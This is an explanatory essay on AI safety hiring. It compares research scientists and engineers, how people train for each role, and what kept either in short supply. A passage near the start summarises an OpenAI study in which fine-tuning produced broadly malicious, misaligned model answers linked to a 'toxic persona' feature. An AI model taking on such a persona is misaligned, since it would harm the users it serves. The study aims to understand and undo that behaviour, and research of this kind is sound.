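# Research scientists and research engineers in AI safety: which role has been in short supply, and why

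## What research scientists and research engineers do, and what makes one of them scarce

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. Much of it now consists of experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job posting that the AI company Anthropic had online in January 2026, lists topics such as supervising models that surpass human abilities, keeping a model harmless in adversarial conditions, deliberately training models to misbehave to study how misbehaviour arises, defending models against attack, and inspecting new models before release. Non-profits, universities and government institutes do similar work.

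Research scientists and research engineers do most of the technical work in AI safety. Employers hire research scientists, who traditionally have PhDs, mainly to choose questions, design studies and interpret results. They hire research engineers, who often do not have PhDs, mainly to build, run and debug experiments and the software those experiments need. Organisations in the field have said for years that they cannot find enough of the right people, but they have not always meant the same kind of people. Identifying which role is short of people requires knowing what each contributes to a piece of research.

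### One experiment, from question to paper

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, illustrates these steps. It followed up on a puzzling result from Betley and colleagues, who had fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small, specialised dataset. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The OpenAI team asked when this happens, why, and how to undo it. In the traditional division of labour, choosing that question is the scientist's job.

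The team also had to design the experiment, which included deciding what would count as misaligned. They chose answers that show malicious intent to harm or control humans, or that promote illegal or unethical acts. A model that merely expressed a wish for more power did not qualify. They tested each model on 44 prompts, had GPT-4o grade the answers against a written rubric, and read samples of the high-scoring answers to check the grader. For comparison, they planned three datasets for every subject, one of correct advice, one of obviously wrong advice and one of subtly wrong advice. They also repeated the tests on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, to check whether that training was affecting the result.

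Running all this is traditionally the engineer's job. The team prompted GPT-4o to write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, with three kinds of answer to each question, or about 144,000 answers in all. Three runs on each of the 24 datasets produced 72 fine-tuned models, not counting those trained on the insecure code or the second round on the model without safety training. The team also ran reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer, and rewarded wrong answers. Those models grew more misaligned as training went on, but also more incoherent, so the team used the latest saved copy of each that still gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time. An engineer who made that seemingly routine choice carelessly would have changed the paper's results.

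To find out why the effect occurs, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate components, in this case 2.1 million, that a person can try to interpret. The team ranked the components by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad advice, took 1,000 candidates, amplified each one to see whether the model turned malicious, and ended with ten. Building such a tool at that scale is engineering. The scientific work includes deciding that this comparison would answer the question and reading the documents that most activate a component to work out what it represents. One of the ten responded to what the team named a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it improved the misaligned models.

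The remaining work was to draw conclusions and write them up. The team reported that a further 200 harmless training examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code. They also argued that the model probably already contained some representation of bad character, because a bare score carries very little information and yet produced the same broad effect. Employers traditionally pay scientists to make inferences like this one.

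This division of steps follows the convention in Huyen's *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, which says that, "loosely speaking", scientists come up with original ideas and engineers set up and run the experiments that test them. Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, divides the work task by task. Scientists have primary responsibility for designing and analysing experiments and for publishing, and often delegate data processing. Engineers need extensive skill in making code fast, while scientists need only the basics. But engineers in this scheme also "often" propose new algorithms. The byline of the OpenAI paper marks six of its nine authors as core contributors but doesn't sort them into scientists and engineers.

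### How the titles merged

Other papers do list who did what, and the division between research and engineering appears in some but not in others. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early Anthropic paper, marked six authors as core research contributors and three as core infrastructure contributors. One of the three, Andy Jones, was arguing at about that time that the boundary between the two kinds of work was dissolving. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study of models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, credited Mrinank Sharma with helping to set the direction, leading the project, writing much of the paper and carrying out one of its two main analyses, while others supplied models and infrastructure. For *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector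 for AIs* (2025), a single author proposed the project, developed many of its central ideas and ran the final experiments.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles again. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan conceived the project, and Peter Kirgis and Andrew Schwartz implemented the agents and led the analysis of their logs. Four papers are far too few to establish a trend from separate roles to merged ones. A project's size may explain the division of roles better than its year does. Askell and colleagues were working with models of up to 52 billion parameters, which takes people who do little but keep the infrastructure running, whereas one person can run a small study from start to finish.

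Employers have gone further than authors in giving up the distinction. Anthropic's alignment job notice covers both jobs, with one pay band of $315,000 to $340,000, and is aimed at candidates who could describe themselves "as both a scientist and an engineer". In mid-2025, the company wrote on its careers page, *Join the team*, that the boundary between engineering and research "has dissolved with the advent of large models". Research and engineering hires shared the title Member of Technical Staff, and all the company's papers had engineers among their authors, often as first author. A later version of the page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, omits the sentences on the dissolved boundary and the shared title but keeps the line that engineers do lots of research and researchers do lots of engineering. Companies rewrite recruitment pages for many reasons, so the edit is weak evidence of any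 change in how people work there.

Piskala generalises from statements like these. He places research scientists, research engineers, applied scientists (who turn research into products) and machine learning engineers (who keep models running in those products) on one continuum. He argues that nearly everyone on it now needs some ability to build large systems, run rigorous experiments and follow the literature. His evidence is public job descriptions and what companies say about themselves, which he admits can be aspirational. He did not measure whether organisations with blurred roles do better, and he limits his claims to 2024 and 2025. The paper is a good guide to what employers say they want, but it has only scattered testimony about how people spend their working days.

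*Join the team* also reports that the candidates Anthropic interviewed were "strongly bimodal" in their engineering and research experience, and that the company had designed its interviews accordingly. Anthropic advised people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they would do much better in the interviews. So although the two jobs may have merged, the applicants still came in two kinds, and an employer can run short of one kind even if it gives both the same job title.

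All this makes any count by title unreliable. A joint posting belongs under both roles or neither, and a Member of Technical Staff could be doing either job. Joint postings can also describe different jobs. Anthropic asks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering and treats published papers as a bonus. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, advertised for a *Research Engineer/Scientist* in 2026. It looks first for several papers at leading conferences or research contributions at a leading laboratory, and decides during hiring which of the two titles fits the applicant. A research director there selects the projects, so even someone hired as a scientist has limited say over the research question, though substantial freedom in how to pursue it.

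Titles can also change without the work changing. Huyen's *Understanding roles and titles* recounts that in 2018 the ride-hailing company Lyft renamed its data analysts "data scientists" and its data scientists "research scientists". In July 2025, NDTV reported, Elon Musk declared that xAI would drop the word "researcher" and call everyone an engineer. A count by title would have suggested that Lyft had hired many research scientists and that xAI had no researchers left. It is more useful to count by task, looking at who chooses the questions, who builds and runs the experiments, and which of those things a given applicant can do.

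### Five signs of scarcity, and how each misleads

Even if job titles clearly separated the two roles, nobody could observe a shortage directly. People infer one from posts that stay unfilled, the number of qualified applicants per post, pay, what an employer would give up for the next hire, and employers' survey answers about what they need.

Vacancies are the easiest evidence of a shortage to collect. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) collected them for the research organisation Epoch AI in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, and warned that one "Research Engineer" listing might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. In early March 2026, they found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. When one department expands quickly, the share of every other can fall while its number of openings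 rises, and the sales share at Anthropic had been only 17% a year earlier. The low research shares therefore don't show a loss of interest in researchers. A listing that stays up for months is also ambiguous, because the employer may be getting no suitable applicants or may be hiring from it continuously.

The number of applicants per post would be a better sign of scarcity if people agreed on who is qualified. The raw number mostly reflects how attractive and well known the employer is, and someone who applies to ten laboratories is counted ten times. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, notes that a typical hiring process accepts only 1 to 10% of applicants, so an employer three times keener to hire than average would still reject most of them, accepting only 3 to 30%. Competition among the finalists is better evidence. 80,000 Hours had seen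 posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier attract so many good candidates that the employer could not tell which were best, which suggests that a shortage was easing.

Pay is an unreliable sign of scarcity in AI safety. A shortage would normally raise pay, but it may not rise much here, because people who choose safety work for its purpose respond weakly to money and a raise for one newcomer can oblige an employer to raise everybody. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that lifts salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh. If the original salary was $100,000, the new person costs $110,000 plus another $100,000 in raises for the others, about double the old average. An employer may prefer to leave the post empty, so a shortage can exist with flat pay. High pay, in turn, doesn't necessarily indicate a shortage. The Center for AI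 Safety offers $140,000 to $200,000 for its joint role, well under Anthropic's band, most likely because Anthropic has more money. Scientists often earn more than engineers, but Huyen attributes the difference in titles mainly to bureaucracy and academic standing. Where both jobs share one pay band, it is impossible to tell from pay which is harder to fill.

One can also ask an employer what it would give up, such as donations, to have one more person of a given kind. This is closer to the economic idea because the employer has to weigh the hire against something else it values. 80,000 Hours and others have similarly called an organisation "talent constrained" when someone who could take an important job there would typically help it more by doing so than by earning to give, that is, by taking a well-paid job elsewhere and donating. But surveys have tended to ask about the last hire. Organisations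 told 80,000 Hours that they would pay a great deal to keep people they had recently taken on. Those people had already been found, whereas hiring another would bring the cost, delay and risk of a new search, so a laboratory can value its most recently hired engineer very highly and still be right not to look for another.

Finally, employers can say they need a role without committing to hire for it. They usually have the coming year in mind, while a person deciding what to study has to think 5 to 20 years ahead, and needs can change quickly. 80,000 Hours began asking about needs over five years for this reason. Survey results also depend heavily on the categories offered. If respondents can choose only between money and "talent", their answers can't show whether they are short of engineers.

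### A shortage amid rejections

From 2015, 80,000 Hours helped popularise the phrase "talent gap". It published a clarification after a 2018 survey of organisations, because readers had taken the phrase to mean that anyone talented would be welcome. It explained that fields lack people with particular skills, and that more specific skills are harder to hire for. A talent gap might therefore be evidence that most people *cannot* easily contribute. For AI safety, it listed machine learning researchers able to do field-defining work, people who could run small organisations, strategy researchers for questions that nobody had yet framed properly, and policy experts able to work in government. It did not list research engineers. If a gifted programmer read about a shortage in AI safety and then received five rejections, this was not necessarily a sign of bad faith, since the shortage may well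 have been of people with other skills.

The clarification also used the word "bottleneck" for the resource a field most needs in order to make progress. The stricter sense is the input whose shortage limits output, so that more of anything else adds little. An invented example shows how this works. A laboratory has two scientists, each of whom can design 3 experiments a month, and two engineers, each of whom can run 2. It has designs for 6 experiments and hands for 4, and it completes the smaller number:

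output = min(3 × scientists, 2 × engineers) = min(6, 4) = 4

A third engineer would raise output to 6, while a third scientist would raise the number of designs to 9 and leave output at 4. This laboratory could turn away a hundred excellent scientists and still truthfully say that it cannot find the people it needs. The shortage of engineers ends once the third one arrives. A fourth would add nothing, because there are only 6 designs to run, and the laboratory would then need a scientist. If managers' time or computing power limited the laboratory to 4 experiments, neither hire would help. Several organisations in the 2018 survey reported that neither money nor skills held them back.

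Assuming fixed proportions overstates the shortage, however, because scientists can code. Suppose each scientist, working full time at the engineers' job, could run 1 experiment a month, half an engineer's pace. The two scientists would then do best to spend a quarter of their time running experiments, and the laboratory would complete 4.5 a month without hiring anyone. A third scientist would raise output to 5.25, and a third engineer would raise it to 6. The engineer is still the better hire, but now adds only twice as much as the scientist (1.5 experiments against 0.75), who added nothing under fixed proportions. Engineers who can design also soften a shortage of scientists. If each could produce 1 design in a full month, the fourth engineer, who also added nothing before, would add about two thirds of an experiment. The better scientists and engineers can do each other's work, the milder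 a shortage of either becomes. Anthropic's "bimodal" candidates suggest that in 2025 many still could not do both kinds of work equally well.

The arithmetic also treats all experiments as equally valuable. The OpenAI team could have trained its 72 models with a careless definition of misalignment and learned very little from them. A third scientist who helps the team choose and design better experiments may therefore be worth hiring even when the engineers have no time to run more.

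## How people train for each role, and what keeps them out

In 2018, a graduate could expect to study for about five more years to become a research scientist in AI safety, while a good programmer could hope to be ready for a research engineer role in two months. Both routes still exist, but in 2026 some employers look for published papers when hiring engineers, and some will consider scientists with only a bachelor's degree, so the role alone no longer predicts what qualifications an applicant will need.

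### The scientist's route in 2018

Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, asked Leike, then a research scientist on DeepMind's small safety team, how to get a job like his. He recommended starting with a degree in computer science and mathematics, though physics or another quantitative subject would also do. Students should take the harder courses, and choose mathematics courses over applied ones even if the mathematics seemed irrelevant to their plans. They should publish at least one paper before applying for a PhD, because a paper shows that they can do research and lets others judge how good they are likely to be. They should look for a good supervisor, who is often not the most famous one available, since famous professors rarely have much time. They should also attend the main machine learning conferences, having read the papers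 that interest them closely enough to ask the authors questions other people wouldn't.

Leike thought people could learn machine learning itself without a university, since courses, software and nearly all of the field's papers were free online. But none of these taught people to do research. Undergraduates do well if they quickly grasp and remember things that other people already understand, while researchers have to be comfortable working on questions that nobody can answer yet. Researchers also have to be good critics. Leike advised people to ask what was weak in every paper and how they would extend it, and then to ask the same of their own work. He compared this to training one neural network to generate examples and another to judge them, where the generator can't improve much if the judge is poor.

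Leike disagreed with Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, about how people should test their fit for research. Amodei had suggested that they quickly rebuild models from recent papers and see whether they enjoyed it. Leike thought this left out too much. He would look for people who find themselves thinking about unsolved problems in their spare time and who can explain a new idea clearly to someone who doesn't understand it yet. At DeepMind, research engineers specialised in implementing models, which left the scientists more time for conceptual questions. Amodei's test seems better suited to the engineers' job than to Leike's.

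A PhD trained researchers and also gave employers evidence of their skills. Employers usually required researchers to have one, Leike said, but "a PhD is not actually the thing we care about". They wanted a set of skills that people tend to pick up while doing one. People could also acquire those skills in a residency at Google Brain, then a separate research group within Google, and laboratories sometimes hired students away halfway through their degrees.

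How quickly a shortage of scientists can end depends partly on whether a PhD mostly trains people or mostly certifies skills they already have. If it is mostly a certificate, employers can find more scientists immediately by testing applicants in some other way. But employers that drop the requirement will mainly get more applicants who can't yet do the work if the PhD is mostly training. Leike leaned towards seeing it as training. He had noticed that people who became independent safety researchers early in their careers tended not to succeed, and that many rushed into safety work before they had built up their skills.

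A PhD took five or six years in the United States, or three or four in Europe, where applicants needed a master's degree first. Leike completed a master's in Germany and a PhD in Australia, then held a research post at Oxford for about six months before joining DeepMind. PhD places were also hard to get, because many senior people had left academia, leaving few professors to train students, while excitement about machine learning was bringing in more applicants. Those who finished and applied to DeepMind could expect a quiz on computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning.

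### The engineer's route in 2018

Catherine Olsson, a research software engineer at Google Brain, wrote a guide to the engineering route, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). The guide was for readers with a technical bachelor's degree or comparable experience, and enough software skill to pass Google's interview for software engineers. People who met that standard could apply for some safety jobs without knowing any machine learning. For example, OpenAI's safety team was looking for a software engineer to work on projects such as interfaces for people to help train AI systems.

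Research engineers needed more training. Once they knew the basics of machine learning, Olsson expected them to spend at least 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, implementing and debugging its algorithms. She advised them to pick a subfield that mattered to a lab they wanted to join, read a few dozen of its main papers and rebuild a few of the algorithms those papers relied on. They did not have to invent anything, keep up with the latest papers or work on safety at this stage. Olsson also suggested that they email the team they hoped to join before they began, so that its manager could steer them away from skills they would not need.

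Her example was Daniel Ziegler, her fellow interviewee in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Ziegler had left a machine learning PhD at Stanford. In January 2018 he asked Amodei for advice, and then he and a housemate spent about six weeks working full time on reinforcement learning. They read 20 to 30 papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it. That comes to 40 to 60 hours, or at most a quarter of the six weeks.

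They spent most of the remaining time writing code. They built a handful of the standard algorithms and ran them on simple problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, then on harder ones, such as the Atari game Breakout. Each algorithm took 2 to 10 days, and they worked on several in parallel while experiments ran. When one performed badly, they looked for bugs by rereading the code and measuring things like how random the program's choices were, rather than just adjusting its settings until the score improved. They brought one algorithm close to the performance of OpenAI's published version, but had to search OpenAI's code for details as small as how it rescaled the inputs. Ziegler later wished he had spent a little more time on the underlying mathematics. He credited his success in the interview to having practised exactly what OpenAI would need him to do.

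OpenAI hired him, and he also had an offer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. He had prepared for six weeks and paid for his living expenses and some computing time. The PhD he had given up might have taken six years.

Ziegler wasn't a typical programmer, though. He had a computer science degree from MIT and had been accepted for a PhD at Stanford. Olsson had also studied at MIT and left a PhD. Six weeks was enough for someone who already wrote excellent software to learn reinforcement learning, but a beginner would need to learn much more to become a research engineer. One success also doesn't show how many people would fail with the same plan. Both Ziegler and Olsson expected that others could repeat it, and they may have been right at the time, partly because there was less competition. According to Olsson's guide, research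 engineering jobs outside safety were likely to be harder to get than jobs on the safety teams.

### What employers asked for in 2026

Eight years later, a job's title was a poor guide to the degree it required. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) lists a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, three years in software or machine learning, and experience working with research teams. The company's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026) also lists a bachelor's or equivalent, but only two years of engineering experience. For a more senior role, its *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026) lists a PhD "or equivalent practical experience", six years in the field and at least one publication.

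The most academic requirements are in adverts for engineers. The Center for AI Safety aims its *Research Engineer* advert at current PhD students and researchers who have co-authored at least one paper at a leading conference, although exceptional candidates do not need the degree and a research contribution at a leading laboratory can replace the paper. For its *Senior Research Engineer* (2026), the Center looks for a master's or PhD, at least four years of research experience and several papers. The senior engineer takes "full ownership of research projects, from premise to publication", with input from an adviser, which is traditionally a scientist's job.

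Anthropic's advert *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* similarly asks for people who have independently taken research from a vague problem to a concrete result. The team looks for new ways to detect and prevent misuse of the company's models, and its research engineers will choose their own projects and decide when to abandon one. The team aims for about three researchers to every software engineer, and presumably counts these research engineers as researchers.

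Other employers still distinguish between the roles. FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, does so even though it gives everyone the title Member of Technical Staff. It names no degree for its *Research Engineer* role and welcomes strong software engineers who are new to machine learning. For its *Research Scientist* role, it looks for a PhD or several years of research, experience leading projects or playing a senior part in them, and new ideas about alignment.

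The AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, recruits for both roles with a single advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, but lists separate requirements for each. Scientists must be able to write good research proposals and find the flaws in other people's safety claims. They also need research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, scope them well and drop weak ones without guidance. Engineers must have built systems that support machine learning research and must write code to a professional standard. Both must be able to direct AI agents and check their work, a skill that neither Leike nor Olsson mentioned in 2018. Neither role's listed requirements include a degree. The institute's *Research Engineer* advert, for a team studying AI's effects on society, also lists no degree. Its requirements are good Python, one engineering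 specialism and enough machine learning to follow recent papers.

The table compares ten adverts. Four are dated 2026: Google DeepMind's, the AI Security Institute's two, and the Center for AI Safety's advert for a senior engineer. The other six are undated, so some may be older.

| Employer and post | Degree | Experience or other proof | Tests listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, engineer/scientist, alignment | Bachelor's or equivalent | Significant engineering experience, some empirical AI research | Interviews in Python |
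| Anthropic, engineer, Safeguards Labs | Bachelor's or equivalent | Record of driving research projects independently | None |
| Google DeepMind, engineer, safety and alignment | Bachelor's or equivalent | 3 years in software or machine learning, work with research teams | None |
| AI Security Institute, engineer/scientist, model transparency | None named | Scientists: research on language models. Engineers: building systems for research | Technical assessment, research and behavioural interviews |
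| AI Security Institute, engineer, societal impacts | None named | Python, one engineering specialism, work in a research team | None |
| FAR.AI, engineer | None named | Significant software or machine learning experience | 72-minute programming test, two interviews, paid trial of up to a week |
| FAR.AI, scientist | PhD or several years' research | Leading or senior part in research projects | Same programming test, two interviews, paid trial of one to two weeks |
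| Center for AI Safety, engineer | PhD student or researcher, with exceptions | One top-conference paper, or research at a leading laboratory | None |
| Center for AI Safety, engineer/scientist | PhD student or researcher, with exceptions | Several such papers, or research at a leading laboratory | None |
| Center for AI Safety, senior engineer | Master's or PhD | 4 years' research, several top-conference papers | None |

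Employers that describe their hiring tests tend to use ones that resemble the job. Olsson's benchmark in 2018 was an interview for general software engineers. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and its job listing *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* says that there are no general coding puzzles of that kind. Candidates do a take-home test of about two and a half hours and three technical interviews related to the work. Apollo suggests that they prepare by building evaluations of language models, which is Ziegler's method applied to a different subject.

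METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, relies on such tests even more. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* posting combines applications for research engineers, research scientists and leaders of research streams. METR judges candidates "primarily through work tests" and usually adds an in-person trial of about two days. An employer that can watch candidates work has less need for a PhD as proof of ability. But even a two-week trial can't reveal much about whether someone would choose a research question that still looks like a good choice a year later. FAR.AI's trials for scientists can last twice as long as those for ordinary engineers, and its *Senior Research Engineer* posting sets the longer trial for senior engineers too. The extra time may reflect how hard it is to judge people who will work with little supervision.

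### Whether six weeks would still be enough

Someone with Ziegler's software skills who spent six weeks on language models could plausibly apply to FAR.AI, which explicitly says it wants such people. They could also apply to the AI Security Institute's societal impacts team if they had worked with researchers before. METR and Apollo would at least let them demonstrate their skill in a test, if they reached that stage.

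Anthropic's alignment team asks for some experience of contributing to empirical AI research, and rebuilding other people's algorithms may not count. Google DeepMind wants three years' experience, although a programmer who already has it could learn the necessary machine learning in a few weeks. Six weeks of training would qualify almost no one for the Center for AI Safety, because it is very hard to go from a first experiment to a paper at a leading conference in that time.

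These lists are better evidence of who may apply than of who gets hired. The AI Security Institute encourages people to apply if they are unsure whether they qualify, and Anthropic says that candidates need not have every skill listed, so either might hire someone who doesn't meet every requirement. An employer that welcomes newcomers to machine learning may still hire people with years of experience in it if it gets enough applicants.

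Even so, they suggest that the quick route has narrowed since 2018. It still leads to some jobs building and running experiments that other people have largely designed, but not to the growing number of "engineer" jobs that also involve choosing the experiments. Ziegler could practise everything OpenAI would ask of him with a housemate and a list of papers, but an engineer who has to take a project from premise to publication needs research experience, which usually requires a supervisor.

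Applicants may also need to know more about safety. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide saying that people needed less knowledge of the subject than the guide implied. Anthropic asks for some familiarity with technical safety research in its alignment advert, and the AI Security Institute's societal impacts team wants candidates who can show an interest in its field. Applicants could meet these modest demands with a few weeks' reading, but they would have to do it in addition to the programming.

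### Barriers for both

Most of these jobs are in or around San Francisco or in London, as they were in 2018. The Center for AI Safety wants its staff on site. Anthropic prefers candidates for its alignment team to live in the Bay Area and expects all employees to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office. The AI Security Institute's model transparency team meets in person three days a week. FAR.AI, however, hires remotely in most countries, though its scientists have to overlap with the Berkeley working day by two hours.

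People who would have to move country may also need a visa. FAR.AI sponsors visas for staff who work in person. Anthropic sponsors them too, but says it can't do so for every role and candidate. The British institute may be able to hire people of any nationality, but they must pass a criminal record check and basic security vetting, and it strongly prefers people who are eligible for a further counter-terrorism check. Immigration rules can affect applicants even before a job offer, because visa restrictions limit when METR can pay for tests and trials. The longer trials are also hard for people with jobs, who would have to take a week or two off. FAR.AI says it may be able to test them another way.

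Computing power was a minor obstacle in 2018. Olsson wrote that a laptop was enough for simple problems and that readers could buy or rent a graphics processor for larger ones. Today the AI Security Institute regards experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters as a useful extra for engineers, and the Center for AI Safety expects its senior engineers to have run training jobs across many machines. Few people can practise that at home, so most who have this experience will have gained it at a company or university that owns the hardware. This favours applicants who already have a job in the field.

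Personal contacts help as well. Leike's advice about conferences was partly about meeting future colleagues, and before Ziegler started to prepare, he had spoken to the leader of the team he would join. More recently, METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* offered $21,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate, while the Center for AI Safety offers $1,500. METR's bonus suggests that it expected some of the best candidates not to answer an advert, though a bonus doesn't prove that an employer favours people its staff know. FAR.AI, by contrast, tells applicants that emailing their CV will not affect its decision.

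### Barriers specific to each role

Engineers in particular struggle to get research experience without already having a research job. Google DeepMind requires experience working with research teams, and the AI Security Institute wants engineers who have worked in such a team or built tools for one. A programmer at a bank might write better software than most applicants and still not meet this requirement. Contributing to open-source software can help. FAR.AI accepts it as evidence of experience, and the AI Security Institute lists it as a useful extra. In 2018 Olsson also suggested taking an ordinary software job at an organisation that does machine learning, or persuading a current employer to allow a fifth of the week for machine learning work.

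For scientists, publication is the harder part. The Center for AI Safety gives less weight to workshop papers, and even less to papers in many journals, so someone who has published widely in another discipline may have little that counts. It also warns that people with mainly theoretical backgrounds are unlikely to fit. To write the right kind of paper, a newcomer usually needs an experienced researcher to suggest a manageable question and point out when the experiment is wrong. PhD supervisors do this, as do mentors in MATS, a research programme lasting some months that the AI Security Institute mentions as useful preparation for its scientists. Both routes depend on senior researchers, who are also scarce.

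### Why the supply of engineers can grow faster

Many professional programmers already have most of the skills needed to build and run experiments, so laboratories that suddenly want more people for this work have a large pool to draw from. A programmer who decides in January to retrain can put in Olsson's 200 hours and apply in March. Programmers need few senior researchers to teach them, because they can learn from published papers and code and find out within days whether an algorithm works.

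The supply of research leaders depends on how many people can train them. Suppose a field has ten professors, each with four PhD students, and a PhD takes five years. The field then produces eight new scientists a year. Doubling the number of professors would eventually double that, but the first additional scientists would take five years to graduate and would need further experience before they could lead others. If companies responded to the shortage by hiring half of the original ten professors, the field would soon be training only four scientists a year. Leike described something like this in 2018, when demand for researchers was high and few professors remained to teach new ones. People learning to choose research questions also get slower feedback than engineers do. They may have to work on a question for months before finding out that it was a poor choice, so they get only a few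 attempts a year.

However, the supply of scientists can also grow when researchers switch from other fields. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that anyone who could already do machine learning research had all the skills needed for safety research, because the problems require the same tools. On that view, DeepMind was short of people who had both the training and an interest in safety, and persuading a trained researcher to change subject need not take years. A physicist with a PhD would need longer, but Leike thought that reading, an internship and a published paper might be enough. No employer can quickly increase the total number of experienced researchers. Once those willing to switch have done so, further growth depends on universities training more people, or on mentored programmes and junior jobs that teach the same skills.

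The same limit applies to engineers if employers want them to have led research. The Center for AI Safety's senior post requires at least four years of that experience, so higher demand this year can't produce more qualified candidates before 2030. Within months, it can increase only the supply of people who can implement, run and debug experiments.

Bootcamps such as ARENA aim to make Ziegler's preparation available to more people by teaching programmers the engineering skills for safety research in a few weeks. An organiser can add places on such a course far more quickly than a university can add professors. Whether this relieves a shortage depends on how many graduates find research engineering jobs that they would not otherwise have got. Researchers could measure this by comparing how often graduates and narrowly rejected applicants get such jobs. A high hiring rate among graduates would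 not be enough evidence, because many graduates of a course that admits only excellent programmers would be hired even if it taught them nothing.

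## Up to 2020: researchers with PhDs first, then the first engineers

Programmers could retrain as research engineers only once there were experiments to run, and much early work on AI safety involved none. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that made Ziegler an offer, some researchers worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose between actions. They hoped a better theory would clarify what a good AI system should be like. This work produces definitions and proofs, which other mathematicians can check for mistakes but which give a programmer little to build, speed up or debug.

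Olsson told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that proving theorems in decision theory was "a completely different type of work" from deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. She thought engineers could help most where researchers already agreed on the questions, the tools and what counted as progress. She cited work on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people still recognise them but a machine learning system mislabels them. Researchers kept inventing attacks and defences, and a competent engineer could join in. Many other safety questions had no agreed method, and Olsson didn't think anyone knew how to produce one reliably, though some people seemed able to do it.

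A field in that state mostly needs people who can work out for themselves how to approach a problem, a skill a PhD is supposed to teach. Paul Christiano, who later worked on OpenAI's safety team, took a PhD in theoretical computer science before turning to safety. It was also possible to enter the field without a doctorate. MIRI's Nate Soares had been a software engineer at Google, but he had to train in the relevant mathematics first.

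### How human feedback created engineering work

Engineers became useful when safety researchers began testing their ideas on learning systems. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers write a formula for the reward, such as the score in a video game, and the system learns to increase it. For many tasks, nobody can write a good formula. In 2017, Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which they tried to learn the reward from people instead.

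One of their tests used a simulated robot, little more than a hopping leg. The researchers wanted it to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. They showed a person two clips of the leg moving and asked which was the better backflip. After a few hundred comparisons, the system had learned enough about the person's preferences to train the leg to do a backflip.

Although the idea is simple to explain, testing it takes a lot of software. Someone has to connect the simulation to a page where people can compare clips, train one model to predict their choices and another to act on those predictions, and then run the whole process repeatedly to see which details matter. In 2018, OpenAI's safety team was starting to do the same with language. Most of its earlier projects had occupied one researcher, or "one researcher and a half" as Ziegler put it, while the language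 project had about four people.

The team also had more ambitious ideas that still needed prototypes. Christiano's was called amplification. Suppose someone asks whether a transit system design is good. One person gets ten minutes to answer, but can pass on smaller questions, such as what the system would cost and what economic benefits it would bring. The people who receive those questions also get ten minutes each, and can pass on questions of their own. Together they might reach an answer that none of them could have reached alone. The plan was to train models to imitate the people, and to train a model to answer the original question directly. Geoffrey Irving, another scientist on the team, had a related idea called debate.

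Ziegler said that machine learning systems of the time could not imitate even ten minutes of human thought. But the team could build simple versions of a scheme and find out which parts mattered, and it needed engineers to do that.

### The first research engineer on OpenAI's safety team

Ziegler became the team's first research engineer in May 2018. He took over implementation work from its research scientists, which gave Christiano and Irving more time to think about how their schemes should work and let the team test prototypes faster. The scientists supplied most of the main ideas, but Ziegler often decided which experiment to run next or how to make an algorithm perform better.

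He estimated that perhaps 75% of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's: writing models, running and tuning them, and fixing bugs. If that was true of Christiano and Irving, they had only two and a half days a week between them for everything else, including new ideas. An engineer who took over five days of their coding would have tripled that time. The real gain would have been smaller, because scientists still have to explain what they want and study the results. Even so, the estimate helps explain why a team whose scientists could code well might badly need an engineer. It also suggests that one engineer would not be enough, since scientists with more time to think will produce more ideas to test.

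Wiblin asked Ziegler whether OpenAI would have hired somebody slightly worse, or nobody, if it hadn't been able to hire him. Ziegler thought the team would have had one fewer research engineer for at least the next half year. He called both roles "very not replaceable" at that point, and thought people who could contribute their own agenda were probably even harder to replace. He also expected those people to stay scarce for longer. Engineers might become easier to replace as the team grew and drew on a bigger pool of applicants, but he thought there would be room for agenda-setters "for a long time".

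Ziegler's opinion alone would be thin evidence of a shortage of engineers, because he had been at OpenAI for only about four months and was partly assessing his own importance. But the team's hiring supports him. A second engineer had started two weeks before the interview, and another was due the following week. The team might raise its standards if it found good people fast enough, but it intended to keep hiring them as quickly as it found them, so it was evidently short of suitable candidates rather than work for them.

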